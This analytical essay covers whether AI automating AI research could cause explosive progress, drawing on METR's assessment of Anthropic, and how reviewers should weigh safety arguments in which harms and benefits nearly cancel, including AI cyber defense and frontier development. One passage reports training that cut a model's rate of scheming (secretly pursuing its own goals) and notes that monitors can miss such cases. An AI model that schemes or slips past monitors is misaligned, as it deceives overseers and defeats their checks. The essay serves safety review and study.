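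| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can at most double, however many automated researchers there are. Progress with fixed computing power must therefore eventually fade, whatever the value of r.

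In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first model gave about 2.6, which means that labour can readily replace computing power. Their second model took into account that experiments on the largest models need more computing power as those models grow. It gave a result close to zero, which means that labour can hardly replace computing power. Whether the data support an explosion or rule one out therefore depends on what counts as an experiment.

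Naam, one of the sceptics, estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, though he added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed. He and Forethought disagree so much that the evidence cannot show that the feedback is close to the threshold, either above or below it.

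The threshold for r is lower if AI also helps to pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns. As a simplified example, suppose r is 0.8, so that software feedback alone would fade. If every 1 per cent gain in efficiency also brings in enough money for 0.3 per cent more computing power, and research effort rises in proportion to both, the combined feedback is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, just over the 1 needed for explosive growth.

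Their simulation, which they describe as simple, is based on trends in AI progress. In it, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Even if real growth would never become infinite, the result is a problem for a safety plan, because an accurate estimate of r for software, even one below 1, would not show that progress will stay gradual.

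### The doubled pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on how AI is already affecting research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

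The main measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The figure of 1.4 could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, so that part of the acceleration is not real, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

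METR's finding leaves little doubt that AI can add a lot of research effort. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software must supply the whole acceleration, so it has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must then increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easier ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, she puts the present figure at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

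Cotra's last step follows from the growth equation. A single jump in effort speeds up progress temporarily, until A^b grows enough to offset the jump. If a jump doubles the growth rate, and l × g is 0.5 a year, the rate is only 1.4 times its old level after one year and 1.2 times after two. To sustain the doubled rate, effort has to keep growing faster than it did before the jump.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings show that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, while the second looks only slightly stronger. The findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without more computing power, which an elasticity near zero would imply. They do not test the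 more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace. He raises his estimate of the third stage, the one closest to r, only a little, because if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, higher returns are not needed to explain it. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

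The growth equation supports his caution, because it predicts a roughly doubled pace during automation on either side of the knife edge at r = 1. Suppose human effort grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and software progress has settled at a steady rate. AI then multiplies total research effort by a further factor of five over one year. With b = 1, software improves during that year on average 1.8 times as fast as before if r is 0.8, and 2.2 times as fast if r is 1.2. Both figures fall well inside METR's interval. But once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, a thousandfold improvement in software cuts its growth rate to a quarter if r is 0.8 and quadruples it if r is 1.2.

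The pattern within the year might be more informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but sustained acceleration is a better description once its unreleased models are included. However, AI's share of the research was rising throughout, which would sustain the acceleration for a time even if r were below 1.

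METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, though its analysis of particular bottlenecks is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Estimating r would require data on how fast labour and experimental computing power grew and how much progress they produced. The clearest test would come after AI had taken over nearly all the research, when its share could rise no further. If r is 1.2 and the table's other assumptions hold, efficiency would then take about three and a half years to rise a thousandfold. In the first of those years, the growth rate would rise by only about 28 per cent, which is less than the gap between METR's two estimates of 1.4 and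 1.9.

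## How should a reviewer judge a claim that harms and benefits nearly offset each other?

Developers may have less time to correct mistakes after release if AI progress stops being gradual, so a reviewer needs good reason to believe a safety argument before release. Most published safety cases for AI do not depend on large effects cancelling, but two influential arguments weigh one large effect against another. One is that AI helps people defend computer systems at least as much as it helps attackers. The other is that a careful company at the frontier of AI does more good through its influence than harm by speeding up the race.

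### What safety cases usually claim

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have published templates for them. Feakins and colleagues describe most of this work as arguing that a finished model lacks some dangerous capability. One template is for arguing that a model is too poor at hacking to help attackers much. No large terms cancel in such an argument. If tests show that a model can complete 2 per cent of the steps in an attack, it hardly matters whether the true figure is 1 or 3 per cent. The argument can still fail in other ways, for instance if the testers did not know how to bring out everything the model can do.

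Other arguments rest on the claim that the model has the capability but safeguards keep the risk below a threshold. Feakins and colleagues see an implicit argument of this kind in a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The two used deliberative alignment, a training method, to cut a model's rate of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The failure rates of successive safeguards multiply. If a model schemes in 1 per cent of cases and monitors miss a tenth of those, scheming goes undetected in 0.1 per cent of cases. A 10 per cent error in either figure changes that result by about 10 per cent, a sensitivity of only 1, although the true risk is higher if the monitors tend to miss the same cases as the training.

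Somebody then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner of a risk may stop reducing it once the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. A near-tie therefore counts against the developer, who should add another safeguard even if it would cost about as much as the harm it prevents.

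### Attackers, defenders and undiscovered flaws

Software contains flaws its makers have not noticed. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero day when an attacker finds it before the defenders do. The same AI model can search for flaws for either side, so a better model helps both.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model this contest. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. If each side's finds are a random selection, the attackers can expect

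zero days = A × (N − D)/N

because each flaw they find has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defenders. The table shows what happens in a system with 1,000 flaws when a better tool lets each side find 100 more.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days added by the attackers' extra finds | Zero days removed by the defenders' extra finds | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, rising to 200 | 90 | 20 | +70 |
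| 400, rising to 500 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| 500, rising to 600 | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| 800, rising to 900 | 20 | 90 | −70 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so most of what attackers find is new to the defenders. Once the defenders have found nearly all the flaws, attackers can find few that the defenders don't already know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps along its border that an invader can break through, but a large enough army can cover the whole border.

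In the middle rows, the two effects nearly cancel, and the sign of the difference depends on how many flaws exist. If each side goes from finding 400 flaws to finding 500, attackers gain 10 zero days if the system has 1,000 flaws, but lose about 12 if it has 800. A reviewer can't check the total, because it includes flaws that nobody has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automated searching "ambiguous", partly because AI tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. They expect defenders to win clearly in the long run only if their tools can find most flaws, and do so faster than programmers introduce new ones.

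### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, first use of a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these organisations with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent before the launch.

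That last figure can fall even when attackers exploit just as many flaws. If a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws a year and now discloses 2,500, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share exploited falls from 1.4 to 0.56 per cent. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws relative to other large firms outside China. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing many more flaws didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that it has helped defenders. Defenders may benefit later, since attackers can no longer discover a flaw that someone has already fixed.

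Other figures on Glasswing are less encouraging. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who used data that Anthropic had published by 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by Anthropic's count | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
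| Publicly fixed | 217 |

Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger but marked only 15 more as fixed. In October the company said its progress was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to software maintainers who asked for them, which moves much of the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34 and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

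Both accounts can be right. Mosk studied large firms, which have staff to fix their own products. Garrity's count includes reports to open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers. A developer who cited only the results from large firms would overstate how much the model helps defenders in general.

### Building AI in order to make it safer

The argument for working at the frontier is harder to test. Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. As Lawfare quotes the passage, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds that staying out would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian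 powers. He hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds of disaster. In his view, the odds depend on what developers and governments do, so it matters who the developers are.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and quietly weakening its safety pledges. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort. Its newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports more than 1,000 signatories, including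 the physicist Sheldon Glashow, who helped propose the charm quark. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

A philosophical argument goes further and questions safety work itself. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk for her hands lets her climb higher, so she falls further. They argue that AI safety measures may do the same, on four premises:

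1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose a failure now would do 1 unit of damage and a failure after years of safety work would do 50. If safety work only postpones the failure, it makes the damage fifty times worse. But if it reduces the chance of ever having a failure to 1 per cent, the expected damage falls to half a unit. In this example, safety work reduces the expected damage if the chance of failure ends up below 1 in 50. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can get the chance that low, because every safeguard relies somewhere on fallible people or devices.

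The argument also focuses on the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues grant that this can mislead. In their example, a terrorist will attack a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is plainly right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters are coming anyway. But this reply weakens their first premise, that a serious failure is certain.

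### Who estimated each term?

A small bias in the estimate of either harms or benefits can decide the result, so a reviewer should first find out who made the estimates and whether they wanted a particular answer. The cyber claim does fairly well by this standard. Mosk works at a university, used public records that others can check, and tried a second comparison group. The main weakness is that Anthropic chose which firms got access, and the chosen firms may have differed from the excluded ones in ways that also affect how many flaws a firm discloses.

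Most of the estimates behind the frontier claim come from the company that acts on them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei says AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Some critics also have a stake, including Igor Babuschkin, a signatory of the statement who co-founded the rival developer xAI and now runs another AI company. The statement also doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the race or how much good its influence has done.

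An outsider could estimate part of the harm. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is relevant, but it does not show how much of this speed rivals would have reached without Anthropic. To measure Anthropic's influence, a reviewer would have to identify safety measures at other companies that would not exist without Anthropic. The reviewer could start by asking people at those companies who have no stake in the answer.

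### Were the inputs adjusted until the case passed?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn in *Probing the Improbable* of expectation bias, the tendency to keep working on a model until it gives the answer its builders wanted. People who build a model to show that something is safe are likely to look harder for mistakes when it comes out as dangerous. This can bias the result without anyone lying. When harms and benefits nearly cancel, the modelers need only one or two convenient corrections to make the result come out as safe.

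The way people count can have the same effect. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent of its Glasswing findings are genuine. Garrity's figures give a rate of 94.3 per cent if duplicates count as genuine and 72 per cent if they don't. Either definition is defensible, because a duplicate is a real flaw but gives defenders nothing new, since somebody has already reported it. A reviewer should ask developers to choose such definitions before seeing the results.

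The most convenient premise in the argument for frontier work is that powerful AI is coming regardless. If it were coming at the same speed whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic's contribution to the race would do no harm, and any good influence would justify its work. A company could also keep its conclusion while changing the commitments that once supported it, which is part of what the statement's signatories allege. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei changed his position in September, when he wrote that the company's "middle way" was no longer enough and that developers must slow down, so his estimates evidently respond to events. A reviewer could also ask the company to state in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop.

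Ord and colleagues recommend appointing a blue team to assess the risk objectively and a red team to argue that the danger is real, then having each criticise the other. This approach has met some resistance in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected "risk cases", which argue the opposite of a safety case. When harms and benefits nearly cancel, though, the exercise is informative even if neither team wins. If each team can reach its preferred conclusion using assumptions that the other accepts as reasonable, the evidence does not show whether the net effect is harmful or beneficial.

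### What keeps the terms matched, and what would tip them?

The earlier test for a protecting mechanism was to change one large term and see whether the other changes too. Glasswing did something like this by strengthening defenders. One group that responded was outside researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws and had no access to Mythos. Mosk found that after the launch, those who had specialised in the participating firms' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it than before, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. If attackers also shifted to other companies' software, protecting some firms would endanger others, and comparing the two groups of firms would overstate the benefit. The number of exploited flaws did not change, which is some evidence that attackers did not shift.

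It is less clear what would happen if attackers grew stronger. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* discusses a graph of death rates in conflict that shows no clear long-run trend. Some people take comfort from this history, which might suggest that attack and defence tend to keep pace. But the post argues that death rates do not measure this balance, because they also depend on other things, such as how often people fight. A steady record also does not identify a mechanism that would keep the two sides matched when AI changes both.

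The advantage in the Glasswing study came from unequal access. In a US government test that measures how well models can exploit flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while OpenAI's strongest model at the time scored 40.7. Attackers will eventually obtain models as good as the ones defenders used. Whether they then undo the defenders' gains depends largely on how many flaws the defenders have fixed by that time. Take Garfinkel and Dafoe's model again, with 1,000 flaws, but suppose that a flaw remains usable until someone has fixed it:

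| Flaws already fixed | Usable flaws if attackers find 400 | Usable flaws if attackers find 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 240 | 480 |
| 800 | 80 | 160 |

If attackers and defenders each go from finding 400 flaws to finding 800, and defenders fix all they find, attackers end up with 160 usable flaws instead of 240. But if defenders fix only 400 of their 800, attackers end up with 480, twice as many as at the start. Whether the net effect is harm or benefit therefore depends more on repairs than on discoveries, and a repair only helps users who install it. Mosk could observe when firms released fixes, but not whether users installed them. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that many companies can take weeks or months to install fixes. A claim that AI favours defenders is much more likely to hold for a phone that updates itself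 overnight than for a hospital machine that nobody has updated in years.

The race to the top could in principle be a protecting mechanism for the frontier claim. If rivals had to match every safety improvement Anthropic made, a faster race would also be a more careful one. Amodei's account suggests that this has not happened reliably. He wants to slow capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", which would be unnecessary if risk prevention already kept pace with capabilities.

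The harms and benefits are also linked in a way that works against Anthropic's argument. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, which will bring dangerous AI sooner. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion. To the extent that investors trusted the company because of its safety work, that work increased both its influence and its contribution to the race. The benefits and harms can then grow together indefinitely without either clearly exceeding the other.

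The size of the harm depends mainly on how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's influence reduces the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and that the progress it contributes would add 6 points if none of that progress would have happened otherwise.

| Share of that progress rivals would have made anyway | Risk added by speeding up the race | Net change in risk |
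|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 points | −0.8 points |
| 70% | 1.8 points | −0.2 points |
| 60% | 2.4 points | +0.4 points |

The sign changes when the share falls below two-thirds. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, and informed people could reasonably choose any share in this range. The assumption that AI is coming regardless also affects both terms. If rivals are so determined that Anthropic hardly changes when powerful AI arrives, they may also be hard to influence. The argument works best if Anthropic has little effect on how fast rivals develop AI but a large effect on how carefully they do it. That is possible, because a rival might copy a useful safety technique while ignoring pleas to slow down, but Anthropic would need to give evidence for it.

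### What would a mistake cost?

When a reviewer cannot tell whether the net effect is good or bad, the decision depends on what happens if the argument is wrong. Suppose that going ahead gains 1 unit if the net effect is good and loses 10 if it is bad. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the chance of a good effect is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. A narrow difference between two uncertain estimates will rarely justify that much confidence. If the gain were 10 and the loss 1, a 10 per cent chance would be enough.

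In cybersecurity, withholding a useful model from defenders leaves flaws in software until attackers find them, but releasing it too widely may let attackers find those flaws first. Anthropic limited the harm a mistake could do by starting with a small group and adding about 150 organisations in June. It could watch what happened at each stage and stop if attacks increased. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) doesn't have that option, because it cannot take them back.

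The harms and benefits of frontier work are harder to compare because Anthropic's critics think its work could cause an irreversible catastrophe, while Anthropic thinks that leaving the field to careless developers could cause one. Feakins and colleagues observe that in an ordinary risk assessment, the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Infinite harm multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite, and subtracting one infinity from another has no definite answer. A reviewer would therefore do better to compare the probability of catastrophe under each choice.

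Two forces that match on average can still be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues call this problem "equilibrium fluctuation" and illustrate it with Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but disaster follows the first time he falls behind, and it is worse the later it happens. If the damage a failure could do doubles every year, the chance of failure has to halve every year just to keep the expected damage constant, and protection that only keeps pace on average does not achieve this.

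### When the argument itself is wrong

A safety argument can also be wrong in a way that none of its figures reflect. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, Ord and colleagues point out, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

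Suppose the risk calculated in a safety case is 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1 per cent. The possibility of a flaw adds 10 in a million to the overall risk, bringing it to about 11 in a million. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly reduce this total, because ten-elevenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

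The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists have made such mistakes in safety arguments too. One argument that RHIC, an American particle collider, would not destroy the Earth relied on the Moon and stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because observers always find that their own planet has survived, however often other planets are destroyed. They repaired the argument and still found the risk to be tiny.

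The problem applies to every safety argument that gives a very low probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. With a number that small, the chance of an error in the reasoning accounts for practically all the risk.

Cancellation makes this worse because a smaller mistake can ruin the argument. Company A's argument, in the first section, fails only if the company has overestimated its reviewers' capacity sixfold, while for Company B an overestimate of about 1 per cent is enough. Suppose each company's estimate rests on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 5 per cent chance of inflating the estimate by more than 1 per cent and a 0.1 per cent chance of inflating it more than sixfold. If no other error offsets the mistake, the chance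 that at least one assumption ruins the argument is 2 per cent for Company A and 64 per cent for Company B. If a failed argument means a 1 per cent risk of disaster, flaws add about 200 in a million to Company A's risk and 6,400 in a million to Company B's.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion reduce the problem. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black hole risks at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three. Known physics implies that any such black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and those that cosmic rays create would then stop inside the Earth and stars, which have survived. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Multiple arguments help only if they can fail separately, and three arguments that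 subtract the same two estimates would share any errors in them. For the cyber claim, a separate check would be to measure the harm that attacks do, without estimating how much AI helps each side.

Cancellation also changes which way a flaw is likely to push the result. A risk estimate of 1 in a million can hardly fall, so a hidden flaw nearly always means the true risk is higher. When someone claims that harms and benefits nearly offset each other, a flaw could be hiding a large benefit as easily as a large harm. Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to fear harm more. Safety requires precise action, like hitting a small target with a dart, while almost any careless use of a powerful system can do damage. Their point is plausible for accidents, but it does not show that every mistake in an estimate understates harm.

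A claim that harms and benefits balance does not always need precise estimates. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this would not destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the expected losses "balance out". This is reasonable for a pencil, because nobody knows of any way either choice could cause a catastrophe. But people do know of ways a frontier developer could make a catastrophe more likely, and of ways it could help to prevent one. Not knowing which effect is larger is no reason to treat them as equal.
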